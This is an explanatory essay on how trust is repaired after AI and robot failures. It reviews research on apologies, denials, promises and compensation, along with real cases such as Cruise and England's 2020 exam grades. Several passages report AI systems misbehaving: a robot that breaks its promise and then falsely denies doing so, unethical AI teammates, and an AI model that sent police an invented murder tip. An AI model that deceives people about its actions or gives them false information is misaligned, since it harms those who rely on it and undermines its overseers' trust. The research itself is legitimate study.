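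Distrust of an AI seems to spread less easily to the people who work beside it. In the missions Schelble and colleagues studied, whether the AI acted ethically was mostly unrelated to how much participants trusted their human teammate, although it affected their fear and scepticism towards that person.

The organisation that uses the system may also escape some of the damage. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (Journal of Marketing, 2021), by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, reports that consumers were more forgiving of a brand when the error that harmed it was made by an algorithm rather than a human. These were marketing errors, and people might be far less forgiving of a hospital that denied someone a bed. But if the pattern holds there, a hospital that blames "the algorithm" would protect its own reputation partly to the detriment of other hospitals, whose patients would become more suspicious of systems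 that had made no error.

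## Apologies, denials and promises from AI systems

When a family complains, a hospital can have its staff reply or let the ranking system reply. Chatbots already apologise often, for factual errors and for declining requests. Researchers have tested whether such statements restore trust, mostly after a machine made an ordinary mistake and only occasionally after it did something people thought was morally wrong.

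### The parts of an apology

Saying "sorry" is only one part of an apology. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six. The table matches five of them to the beliefs they should change, using case A, in which the hospital's system misreads a laboratory value. (The wording is invented, and in practice one sentence may change several beliefs.)

| Part | Example | Belief it should change |
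|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I am sorry that your mother had to wait." | That the speaker doesn't care about the harm |
| Admission of responsibility | "The mistake was mine." | That the speaker hides its faults |
| Explanation | "I misread a blood test." | That the cause could be anything, including something worse |
| Promise | "From now on I will send unusual results to a doctor." | That the same thing will happen again |
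| Offer of repair | "A doctor will check today's ranking." | That nobody will put the harm right |

The sixth part, a request for forgiveness, gives the injured person nothing new to believe. It asks her to respond.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, explain that a denial should change what people believe caused the failure. For example, if a laboratory sent the wrong value to a ranking system, the affected family has no reason to think worse of the system. A promise should change what people expect next, even if their view of the past stays the same. Esterwood describes both more critically in another paper, writing that denials work by misinforming people and promises by encouraging them to forget.

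Researchers don't always include the same parts in an "apology", which makes their results hard to compare. In a Yale experiment, a robot expressed regret, took the blame, said what had gone wrong and promised not to do it again. In a University of Michigan experiment, a robot said only, "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." If the first apology works and the second doesn't, any of the extra parts could be the reason.

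A full apology for a contested decision may be impossible. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, summarise twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith looks for in the weightiest apologies. Among these, the speaker names the moral principle it broke, shares that principle with the injured person, and no longer stands by its decision. A hospital that keeps ranking patients by expected years of life fails the last condition. The speaker should also be responsible for the decision, which is doubtful for a program that did not choose its own rule. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot's apology has the form of an apology but is empty. An empty apology could still affect trust, and experiments can test whether it does.

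### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati used a robot to test what Kim and colleagues had tested with a job candidate. Eighty-two people from Yale and the surrounding town each sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game in which both players shot asteroids for points. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they had to use either to score points for every asteroid on the screen or to freeze their opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

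Echo promised before the third round not to freeze the other player, then froze them during that round anyway. With half the players, it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, so the act looked like a failure of competence. With the other half, it cheered, "Yes! You're immobilized!", so the same act looked like a failure of integrity.

After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pushing the button and said it didn't know how the freezing had happened. When it had blamed the wrong button, it repeated that explanation in its apology and accepted the fault. When it had cheered, it admitted, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." Both apologies ended with a promise that it would not happen again.

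In the next round, the players received their own power-up and could take revenge by freezing Echo. Revenge usually meant scoring fewer points. Players who froze Echo scored about 58 points on average with their power-up, while those who shot the asteroids scored about 90.

| How Echo reacted at first | What it said later | Players who froze Echo in the next round | Trust in Echo after the game, 1 to 7 |
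|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% (3 of 21) | 3.54 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% (6 of 21) | 2.73 |
| Cheering | Apology | 30% (6 of 20) | 2.88 |
| Cheering | Denial | 60% (12 of 20) | about 3.2 |

(The numbers of players follow from the percentages, and the last trust rating from the other averages that Sebo and colleagues published.)

Half as many players retaliated after an apology as after a denial, whether Echo had seemed clumsy or malicious. In the human experiment of 2004, by contrast, denial was the better answer to a charge of dishonesty. But the tax accountant was denying a rumour, while Echo was denying something the player had just watched it celebrate. The numbers are also small. Among comparisons between single groups, only those between the bottom row and each of the others reached or approached statistical significance.

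The trust questionnaire results were closer to the human pattern. After an apparent accident, players trusted Echo more if it had apologised. After an apparent betrayal, they trusted it slightly more if it had denied the act, though that difference was not statistically significant. The group that retaliated most therefore did not report the lowest trust in Echo.

Sebo and colleagues suggest that players' use of the power-up reflected a gut reaction and their questionnaire answers a more considered judgement. Timing could also have contributed, because players filled in the questionnaire after the tenth round, and Echo had received another power-up in round eight and used it on the asteroids. Revenge also differs from distrust, since a player can retaliate in anger and then expect fair play. The two were only loosely related. Players who froze Echo at the first chance later gave it an average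 trust rating of 2.70, compared with 3.27 from the others.

The apology may itself have lowered the later rating. Players who saw Echo cheer and then apologise agreed very strongly that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7). Those who saw it cheer and then deny the act agreed less (5.05), although the denial was itself a lie. The apology reminded players of the promise and confirmed that Echo had broken it. It may have calmed them for a round but left them surer that Echo was dishonest.

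The gap in retaliation soon faded. Among players who saw Echo cheer, 45% froze it at the first opportunity, but the group used only about 19% of its next two power-ups that way. Among players who heard about the wrong button, the figure stayed at about 21% throughout. Sebo and colleagues do not explain the change. Some players evidently felt one act of revenge was enough, since 12 of the 27 who froze Echo straight away never did it again, while 11 did it every time. Most players said they were thinking about strategy, which favoured using power-ups on the asteroids. Echo's good behaviour in round eight can explain only the last of the three choices.

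The end of retaliation does not prove that players trusted Echo again. All four trust ratings were below the middle of the scale, and nobody rated Echo before it broke its promise. Every player heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment cannot show whether Echo would have done better by saying nothing.

People are also willing to punish machines outside this game. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as they did to punish unfair humans.

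### When an AI teammate acts unethically

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, studied 40 teams, each with two people and an AI teammate. The teams completed three missions, and in each mission the AI did something ethical or unethical and then offered an apology or a denial. People with an unethical AI teammate trusted both it and the team as a whole less. Neither the apologies nor the denials effectively restored their trust. The teams with an unethical AI scored no worse than the others and finished sooner.

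This result bears directly on moral failures, but it has two possible explanations. Words may be unable to repair trust after a moral wrong, or the apologies may have failed because the AI acted unethically again in the next mission, which would make anyone doubt the apology. Echo, by contrast, kept its word after apologising. The study by Schelble and colleagues was also small. If they divided the teams evenly between the two kinds of conduct and the two replies, each combination had only ten teams, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

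In the second part of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people worked on a task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised for them or denied them. Focus groups held afterwards suggest that these replies did not repair the damage. Participants thought worse of the AI and trusted it less, but they could still trust it to perform its tasks.

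These people seem to have kept their belief in the AI's ability while losing some of their belief in its integrity. A doctor in case B might similarly keep using the hospital system's survival estimates, which she considers accurate, but refuse to let it decide who gets the bed. An assurance that the system will work better would be no use to her, because she never thought it worked badly. Although people in focus groups hear one another's answers and may drift towards agreement, the distinction between ability and integrity can show up in these groups, whereas a single trust score would hide it.

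### How much words help after ordinary mistakes

Most of the evidence on machines concerns mistakes. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, the researchers behind the Michigan experiments, combined 22 robot studies with a total of 3,763 participants, each of which included a group whose robot did not try to repair trust. They found that repair attempts raise trust, and that apologies and explanations raise it most, but that the overall effect is small (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

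By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, that would be a gain of about a quarter of a point. About 58% of the people who heard the repair would trust the robot more than the average person who heard nothing. Researchers would need roughly 400 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of that size reliably, but the 22 studies averaged about 170 people each across all their groups, so chance alone would make some of them find a benefit and others find none.

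Moral failures probably contributed little to this average. In a review of the same field, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that researchers had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence by robots. They suggested, as possible examples, a robot that undermines one teammate to serve another or one that ignores what people tell it. So the small benefit is mainly the effect of words after a competence failure. It does not contradict the study of unethical teammates, in which apologies failed. That study could also easily have missed a benefit this small.

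Newer chatbot experiments have found clearer benefits, again after competence failures only. In Konopka and Wiesche's *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (2025), 357 people dealt with a customer-service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologised, explained the particular error or offered alternatives than when it attempted no repair. Asking the customer questions did not raise trust. People responded better when the chatbot solved the problem itself than when it needed their help.

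In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built Lego cars with instructions from an AI assistant. They trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. This is encouraging for honesty, but it may not apply as well to a family learning why a system refused them a bed, because they usually can't reverse the decision the way a builder can remove a wrong brick.

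An apology and an explanation can restore trust equally but lead to different behaviour. In a 2026 experiment reported by TU Dortmund, a German university, 261 people talked to AI agents that had a simulated system failure. Human-like replies and technical explanations restored their stated trust about equally, but people were more likely to keep using the agent after an explanation. Perhaps people need to know when the agent will work in order to use it, and can learn that from an explanation but not from an apology.

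### Whether people think a machine can be sorry

A small average benefit could mean a large benefit for some people and none for others. An apology might work only on people who think the machine could feel regret. Esterwood and Robert tested this with 400 Americans in a virtual warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number. In most groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth trips.

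Depending on the group, the robot responded to each mistake by apologising, promising to do better, denying the mistake or staying silent. In its denial, it claimed to have picked the correct box "so something else must have gone wrong". In a fifth group, the robot made no mistakes. Before the task, participants rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings such as regret or pain (conscious experience) and could plan and pursue goals (intentional agency). The main analysis covered the 320 people whose robot made mistakes.

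People who attributed more conscious experience to the robot responded better to its apologies. For each extra point on the conscious experience scale, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable if the robot apologised and 0.15 points more favourable if it said nothing. The difference of 0.29 points was statistically significant. Ratings of the robot's intentional agency did not significantly change the effect of any reply on trust.

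Esterwood and Robert conclude that perceived conscious experience also makes denials more effective, but their evidence for this is weaker. The corresponding figure for denials was 0.32, which differs from zero but not significantly from the 0.15 for silence, so people who see feelings in a robot may simply forgive it more easily whatever it says.

The researchers also checked whether the replies became less effective from the first mistake to the third, and found no clear sign of it. This is further reason to doubt that repetition alone makes apologies less effective, at least over three mistakes.

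The participants already held their views of the robot's mind before the experiment, so it doesn't show that making a robot seem more conscious would make its apologies work. The robot's error, a wrong box, was also a failure of competence. After a moral failure, believing that the machine has a mind could make matters worse, because something that can regret harm might also have intended it. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who see intentions in a robot may hold it more responsible.

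People's responses to an apology may depend on their attitudes as well as their beliefs about minds. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, optimistic participants saw a single error as normal and were largely indifferent to the robot's apology. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot visibly corrected itself than about its expressions of regret. Apologies may therefore do least for people at either extreme, because optimists have little trust to regain and pessimists want proof that the robot has corrected itself.

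### Taking the blame or shifting it

A speaker who apologizes can accept the blame ("I misread the result") or place it elsewhere ("the laboratory sent the wrong result"). Between people, accepting the blame regained more trust after a competence failure, while placing it elsewhere regained more after an integrity failure. Experiments with machines have tested only competence failures, and their results conflict.

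Some research supports accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials sometimes worked worse than silence.

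The kind of apology that works may depend on how human the AI seems. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* describes an investment game in which 193 people received stock-market advice from an AI that was either human-like or machine-like. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, the human-like AI restored more trust when it blamed itself, while the machine-like AI restored more when it blamed something else.

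A more recent paper also found an advantage in shifting the blame. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a software vendor's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave good advice at first and then made an obvious error. The researchers measured reliance as "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's:

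weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, is advised that the answer is 80 and settles on 70 has a weight of advice of 0.5. After an error and an apology, this measure fell by 0.45 for the AI adviser and by 0.34 for the human adviser. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair either people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it.

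Giving a cause for the error helped restore reliance when people were estimating weights, but not when they were judging attractiveness. External causes worked better than internal ones. OwnYourAI suggests that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, an AI that admits a limitation gives people a reason to expect the same error again, whereas one that blames its input does not.

Internal and external causes are hard to separate for a machine, though. The AI that blamed itself said it did not yet support certain features of the image, while the AI that blamed something else said the information fed into it had not included similar images. In both cases, the developers had built a tool that couldn't handle the image.

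Participants in these experiments did not judge deliberate choices, where shifting the blame would mean something different. In case B, a message from the ranking system attributing the rule about years of life to the hospital's board would be accurate. Many people would hold the humans responsible anyway. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people how far chatbots control their own actions, about 31% of the answers mentioned the humans behind them, and about 39% described chatbots as only programs.

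### Apologising for bias

Ashktorab and colleagues come closest to testing a chatbot's apology for a moral failure. They showed 162 people short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot gets a reservation time wrong, and in the third it invents a research paper.

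The participants then chose between two apologies at a time. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, which for the career advice was the stereotypes in the chatbot's training data. The empathic one described the harm, in this case that a biased suggestion can unfairly limit people's choices. A corrected answer followed each apology.

People liked explanations best overall, and clearly preferred them when the chatbot gave the wrong time. When it invented a paper, they had no clear preference. When it gave biased advice, they preferred empathy to either alternative, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry" (p = 0.33). Some took the explanation as a justification of the chatbot's sexism or an attempt to blame its training data. Explaining the cause can therefore sound like an excuse after a moral failure, even if it would reassure people after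 an ordinary mistake.

Participants disagreed about whether the career advice was wrong, which makes it a contested case. In their written comments, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One person thought Alice was being oversensitive, and another saw "some pretty blatant sexism". An apology that satisfies the person who saw sexism will seem grovelling to the one who thought Alice was oversensitive, and some participants found the empathic version excessive.

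Preferring an apology is also different from trusting the chatbot that gives it. Every participant had to choose between two apologies, with no option to reject both, and each conversation ended with Alice thanking the chatbot. Participants said they would be less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it had shown bias or invented a paper than after it had given a wrong time, but that question was about the mistake, not the apology.

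People who attributed less agency to chatbots, which here included understanding feelings and telling right from wrong, were more likely to prefer the empathic apology. This seems to conflict with the warehouse experiment, where people who saw less feeling in the robot responded less well to its apologies. But a person can find a warm reply more pleasant to read without trusting the machine more.

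Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that a chatbot apologising for bias should explicitly acknowledge the offence, recognise its effect and commit to improvement. Moral admission, in which the apologiser admits that the act was wrong, may be the most important part of an apology after an integrity failure, but a review they describe found that it had received relatively little study.

### Promises that a machine may not be able to keep

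People have to imagine less to accept a machine's promise than to accept its regret, because a machine can do better next time without feeling anything. In the warehouse study, people's response to a promise did not depend on how much conscious experience they thought the robot had. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, a report on an earlier study by Esterwood and Robert, describes promises as better than apologies or denials at supporting people's belief in a robot's integrity and benevolence.

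*WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. A failure after a promise counts against the robot both as an error and as a broken promise. The warehouse robot said, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." It then fetched two correct boxes before getting the sixth wrong, and repeated the same sequence before the ninth.

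As a hypothetical example, suppose that a promise raises trust by 0.5 points if the machine keeps it and lowers trust by an extra 1.5 points if the machine breaks it. The promise then raises trust on average only if the chance of keeping it is above 75%. A robot that picks the wrong box at random 30% of the time should not promise to get even the next box right, and it has only about a one in three chance of keeping a promise to get the next three right.

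People take their own promises to machines quite seriously. In the asteroid game, 20 players said afterwards that they had promised not to freeze Echo, and 18 of them never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise first. Only about half of the other players never froze it. Sebo and colleagues suspect that the players who promised were more trusting to begin with, and those players did rate Echo as more trustworthy.

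Echo could keep its promise in round eight because the researchers had programmed it to. Outside the laboratory, too, a ranking system's future behaviour depends on the people who maintain it, whereas a person who promises to change can at least try to. A customer-service chatbot that starts every conversation from the same settings may apologise for a mistake and repeat it the next day. A sensible listener would therefore ask who is behind the promise and whether they can keep it.

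In case A, the hospital can promise to fix how the system reads laboratory values, and engineers can make that fix. In case B, "it won't happen again" would be false unless the hospital dropped its rule. The hospital could make a smaller promise, such as a doctor's review of every refusal or advance notice of any change to the rule. Families who reject the rule would still reject it, but they could check whether the hospital had kept its promise.

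In case C, where somebody secretly set the system to favour profitable patients, even a sincere promise may have little effect at first. In the money-passing game by Schweitzer and colleagues, a promise initially restored far less trust in a partner who had lied than in one who had only been selfish. To believe a ranking system's promise to ignore profit, people would have to trust a hospital that had already deceived them.

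## Compensation, correction and outside checks

A hospital that secretly set its AI system to favour profitable patients can promise to stop even if it doesn't intend to. It can also pay the families it harmed, remove the setting or let outsiders inspect the system. Actions like these may persuade people who no longer believe what the hospital says.

### What a deed adds to a promise

An apology costs almost nothing, so honest and dishonest organisations can both afford one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A payment can separate the two kinds of organisation, but only if it is large enough. Suppose that a hospital that means to reform would gain €10 million from the return of its patients, while one that means to cheat again would gain €2 million before somebody caught it. Only the first would find it worthwhile to pay the families €3 million. Either would pay €1 million,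 so a payment of that size should tell the families little. (These numbers are invented.)

A correction has a different advantage, which is that somebody can check it. If a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the profit setting has been removed, an announcement from the hospital should raise her confidence only to 56%, assuming the hospital would certainly announce a real removal and she thinks there is an 80% chance it would announce a false one. A report confirming the removal from an independent engineer who is right 95% of the time would raise her confidence from 50% to 95%. But if the hospital picked the engineer, and she suspects that he would pass a faulty system half the time, his report should raise it only to about 66%.

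Some actions limit future harm regardless of anyone's intentions. If nobody can change the ranking rule without an outside board's consent, the doctor can rely on the system because she trusts the board, even if she still distrusts the hospital's managers.

Actions that could restore trust are harder to find in case B, where the system openly ranks patients by expected years of life. The hospital thinks the decision was right, so it is unclear what compensation would be for. The hospital could change the rule, but then people who accepted the old one would see a new injustice, and some younger patients would lose beds. An inspector could confirm that the system follows the published rule, but nobody had disputed that it does. An appeal panel with the power to overrule the system might do more for the objectors, if it could consider something other than years of life.

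### A sacrifice worth 40 cents

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a sacrifice adds anything to an apology. In the study, 225 students played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. In each round, both players earned 3.6 points if they both cooperated and 0.03 if neither did. A player who exploited a cooperative partner earned 4 points and left the partner with none. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $10, so it was worth 10 cents on average.

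The partner was a computer program, though the students believed it was another student. It cooperated for five or 15 rounds, then stopped. It either admitted that it had done this deliberately, to do "a little better" for itself, or claimed that the experimenter had taken the wrong card. After several more rounds without cooperation, it apologised to every student and suggested cooperating again.

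Its next offer varied across four groups. It told some students only that it would cooperate if they did. It told two other groups that it would first let them exploit it, for one round or two, and then did so. It asked the fourth group an open question about what it would take to win them back.

The experimenter then announced that five rounds were left. Purely selfish players should not cooperate in any of them. Nobody can reward or punish a choice made in the last round, so each player does better by exploiting the other. Knowing that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to the third, second and first.

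| What followed the apology | Cooperative choices, out of 5 | Cooperated in the last round | Never cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| One free round | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| Two free rounds | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% | 0% |

Students who received a free round cooperated much more than those who received only words, and a second free round made no reliable difference. Bottom and colleagues think the sacrifice served as a sign of genuine commitment. It was too small to work as repayment. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the breakdown had cost a typical student about $2, while a free round was worth 40 cents, only 4 cents more than a round of ordinary cooperation.

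However, the offer was a rather weak sign of the partner's intentions. The two players were stuck earning 0.03 points a round, so the partner gave up only 0.03 points, about a third of a cent, by letting the student exploit it once. A partner who planned to cheat again could easily have afforded that. Another explanation is that the offer changed who took the first risk. After talk alone, a student who cooperated would get nothing if the partner was lying, whereas a student with a free round could play safe and see whether the partner kept its word.

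The experiment provides less evidence about the apology itself. Bottom and colleagues call talk effective because students who heard only talk cooperated more than game theory predicts. But every student received the apology, so the experiment can't show how many would have cooperated without one.

The wording of the open question mattered a good deal. The partner originally asked, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" Of the 43 students who got this version, 26 asked for nothing, and they cooperated an average of only 1.15 times out of five. The researchers suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and had the partner ask what it could do. These students cooperated 3.85 times on average, compared with about 1.9 for all 43 who got the first version, which was no better than talk alone. Because the second group was recruited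 later, the two groups were more likely to differ by chance than if students had been randomly assigned.

Students who made a request usually asked for less than they had lost. Those who asked for more later cooperated less, perhaps because they were angrier to begin with. An organisation that lets its victims say what compensation they want may therefore face smaller demands than it fears, at least when the losses are small sums of money.

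Whether the partner had admitted or denied its intent made no overall difference. Among students who got an open question, those with a short history of cooperation made more cooperative choices after an admission (3.60) than after a denial (2.32). Those with a long history made more after a denial (3.20) than after an admission (2.48), although Bottom and colleagues do not count that difference as statistically significant. Some students clearly did not believe the story about the card.

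Some students may have cooperated because it paid, without coming to trust their partner more. Cooperation paid unusually well in this game, and Bottom and colleagues warn that talk may have less effect where cooperation is riskier or less profitable.

### Signs of repentance

*Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on penance, in which the offender bears a loss, and regulation, in which a rule or control restrains the offender from repeating the transgression.

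The first three experiments suggest that penance and regulation each helped restore trust to the extent that people took them as a sign of repentance. The fourth added apologies, which restored trust in the same way. One would have expected penance and regulation to work differently, since penance concerns the past, while regulation could reassure people about the future even if they thought the offender as bad as ever.

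If that is right, who proposes a restraint should matter as well as what it prevents. Patients are equally safe whether a hospital invites inspectors in before anyone demands it or admits them under a court order, but in the second case the hospital looks caught rather than sorry. The difference should not matter to a judge or regulator who cares mainly about safety, but it gives a hospital that wants its patients back a reason to act early.

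How much deeds help also depends on whether the lapse was one of competence or integrity. In the second experiment, people found signs of repentance more informative after a lapse of competence. A dishonest person has a motive to look sorry, and may pay a penalty for that reason. This suggests that a payment alone would restore less trust in case C, with its secret profit setting, than after a misread blood test.

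Dirks and colleagues studied people, and it is unclear how their explanation applies to machines. Few people would see repentance in a ranking program that had just been given new limits, though they might see it in the hospital that imposed them. Or the limits might make them feel safer, as a guard rail does, without making them think about repentance.

### A robot that pays for what it did

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of compensation by a machine. Participants worked online on a shared task with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust, with moral violations for some participants and performance violations for others. After each violation the robot apologised, denied it, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent, and each participant received the same type of response throughout.

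Moral violations by a robot damaged people's moral trust in it and their willingness to work with it again more than performance violations did. Compensation was the most effective response. It increased trust and willingness to collaborate, and reduced discomfort.

This design fills two gaps in the earlier research: it includes moral violations, and its silent robot shows what happens without any attempt at repair. The result is also more encouraging than that of Schelble and colleagues, who found that apologies and denials from an unethical AI teammate did not restore trust.

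The machine's offences continued throughout both experiments, which may help explain why compensation did well. An apology becomes harder to believe each time the offence recurs, but a payment is still worth having. Customers may stay with a courier that loses one parcel in ten if it always refunds them in full, even if they don't expect it to lose fewer. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, compensation can reduce the risk people perceive without changing their trust. But trust also rose in these experiments, so lower perceived risk cannot fully explain the result.

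Compensation worked best overall, but this does not establish that it repairs trust as much after a moral violation as after a mistake. Nagy and colleagues also class all five responses as communicative, so the compensation came as part of a message from the robot, unlike a hospital's payment to a family. People can also make good the losses in a shared online task, but they cannot give back an intensive-care bed that a patient needed last week.

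*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a related study of people working with robots, also found that integrity failures reduced moral trust more, while competence failures affected performance trust. After either kind of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. People who were generally more trusting were more receptive to apologies, so a robot's apology may do less to restore trust among people who are wary.

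### From the system to the organisation

A ranking program has no money and cannot change its own rule, so the hospital has to pay compensation, and the hospital or its supplier has to correct the rule. People then have to decide whether they trust the organisation, and repairing that trust involves complications that don't arise with a robot in an experiment. The managers responsible may already have left. Employees may also have lost trust, and some respond by withdrawing their effort or obstructing the reforms.

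In 2014, Nicole Gillespie, Graham Dietz and Steve Lockey published a case study of a British utility that had tried to recover from a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. They examined open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and reform of the firm's systems as parts of one effort. This is closer to what organisations do than an experiment that tests one response at a time, but it cannot show how much each part contributed or how the firm would have fared with fewer of them.

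The same difficulty applies to the following four cases.

| Case | Decision | Failure alleged | Main deeds | Permission to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A driverless taxi pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it | Faulty perception, then withholding facts from regulators | Recall, outside investigation, new leadership | California suspended its driverless permits |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | A statistical model lowered about 39% of teachers' proposed A-level grades | An unfair rule | Withdrawal of the model's lower grades | The government gave up the model, but the regulator kept its role |
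| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials, guided partly by a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused parents of fraud | Discrimination and excessive harshness | Compensation, cancelled debts | The tax authority dropped the scoring system but the state went on running the benefits |
| Anthropic, 2026 | An AI model sent police an invented murder tip | False information, then slow detection and reporting | Public report, internet cut-off, changes to training | Anthropic restricted its own tests |

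None of the four seems to have a before-and-after survey of trust in the particular system. Permission to operate is a partial substitute, but it reflects what regulators, ministers and owners decided, which may differ from what the public felt.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

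Up to this point, Cruise's failure was one of competence, like the hospital's misread laboratory value, and engineers could fix it. The company recalled 950 cars to change the software.

The second failure concerned what Cruise told the authorities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video.

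Cruise then hired a law firm to investigate, and published the findings in January 2024. The lawyers found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive. That November, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

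Much like the tax accountant who falsely claimed to know the rules, the company could have admitted a mistake but instead gave people reason to doubt its honesty, which a software update could not fix. By then its chief executive had resigned and it had dismissed other senior managers.

Cruise regained some permission and was testing cars with human safety drivers again during 2024. But it never resumed its driverless taxi service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand the service in a competitive market, so the loss of trust was at most part of the reason.

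### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades using a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's earlier results. When A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of the proposed grades.

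This is the closest of the four to case B, because the model did roughly what its designers intended. Teachers had generally been generous, and accepting their grades would have given the class of 2020 an advantage over other years. But a strong pupil could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' weak results at her school. Reasonable people could disagree about which concern should come first.

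Four days later Ofqual and the government backed down. Pupils could keep the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's, and both the regulator and the education secretary apologised. Unlike a hospital that keeps its rule, Ofqual and the government no longer stood by their decision.

The correction was fast, and anyone with a results slip could check it. It also shifted the burden to other people. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%. Universities had to find room for students they had turned down, and applicants in later years competed with people who had deferred their places. People who cared most about fairness between years had a new grievance, but they were scattered, whereas the downgraded pupils were protesting outside the education ministry.

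An earlier outside check might have helped. The Royal Statistical Society offered expert advisers that spring, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Statisticians would probably have found technical weaknesses, but they could not have settled whether a school's history should count against a pupil, which was what most of the anger was about. Britain's statistics regulator later recommended that public bodies test whether a model is acceptable to the people it affects, as well as whether it works.

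Ofqual kept its role, but the model was abandoned. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, the education secretary said it would trust "teachers rather than algorithms". He was rejecting algorithms in general, a kind of spillover, but one minister's remark doesn't show how widely the public shared his view. Ofqual surveys opinion of qualifications, but these surveys measure confidence in A-levels rather than trust in the model.

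### Compensation in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare-benefits system. Over several years it used software to score applications for risk, and one version raised the scores of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials investigated people with high scores. They often stopped payments and demanded the whole amount back over small errors such as a missing signature, and some families lost their homes.

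The software was only one cause. Officials chose to treat small errors as fraud and read the law as barring them from scaling the penalty to the error, and courts upheld their demands for years. The country's data-protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

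The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, cancelled many of their debts and let them claim more if their losses exceeded that amount. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. These measures cost far more than any penance tested in an experiment.

The compensation scheme's main weakness was how it was delivered. Many parents waited years for a full assessment of their losses. The office that assessed them belonged to the finance ministry, which had also been responsible for the benefits system, so parents had to prove their case to the institution that had disbelieved them. Bottom and colleagues found that the way an offer distributes the burden can matter more than its size, and a long claims process puts much of the burden on the victim.

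The size of the payment also matters more here than it did in the game, where forty cents could signal goodwill to a student who had lost $2. A family that had lost its home needed the money itself, and might have taken a token payment as an insult.

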